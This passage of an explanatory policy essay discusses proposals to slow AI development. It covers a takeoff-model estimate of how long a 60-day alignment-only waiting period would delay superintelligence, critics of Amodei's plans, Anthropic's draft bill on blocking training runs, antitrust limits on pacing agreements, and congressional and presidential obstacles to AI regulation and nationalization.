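The delay may also be short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to test a waiting period during which only alignment researchers can use a new AI model. In the takeoff model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, by about four months, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days. Capability researchers lose little because they keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. For the same reason, alignment researchers gain little from exclusive use of the new one.

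Four months is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei considers so valuable. In these results, each day of a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay, compared with 2.6 for a 14-day wait. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months. These figures depend on one model's assumptions about how quickly AI systems improve each other, but they suggest that the proposed wait needs to be combined with other measures.

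Some critics want a ban instead. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, said that slowing down was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Others, such as Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder cited by Freedom Bunker, think Amodei asks for too much. Le Pogam argues that Amodei's proposal would make the regulator a single point of failure and let large companies write rules that keep out smaller ones. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control the kill switch. This complaint applies more strongly to nationalization, because those officials would also own the model.

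### Who could block a training run

Under a waiting period or a minimum share, the company still makes the final decision. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block the release of a model that fails independent tests, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. But alignment research loses most of its influence before release, when a company starts training the next model or using a new one inside the lab.

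A draft bill that Anthropic later sent to Congress does cover development and internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, but the standard for government action is high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to be foreseeable and near, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department could act only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and the bill would bar every other agency from suspending a model.

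That bill requires the government to show that a model is dangerous, while Hastings-Woodhouse's plan requires the developer to show that it is safe. The difference would decide many cases because alignment researchers often won't know whether a model is safe. A judge couldn't stop a training run because of that uncertainty, but a board could refuse to approve it. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's November outline would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, which is a move toward the stricter standard.

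The companies could agree to slow down, but competition law is an obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A single state project wouldn't have this problem. Congress could also remove it by passing an exemption, which would be a much smaller step than buying the companies.

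Any strong law would be difficult to pass at present. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin is more hopeful about measures that both parties already like, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports, and about attaching provisions to bills Congress has to pass anyway.

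A president could also veto the protections in a state project, since Hastings-Woodhouse's board would need an act of Congress too. The president might be able to take control of the labs' computing power under the Defense Production Act without a new law, although Hastings-Woodhouse says lawyers dispute this. Nationalization could therefore happen before there are any rules directing AI labor to alignment, and under a president who had refused to impose those rules on private companies.
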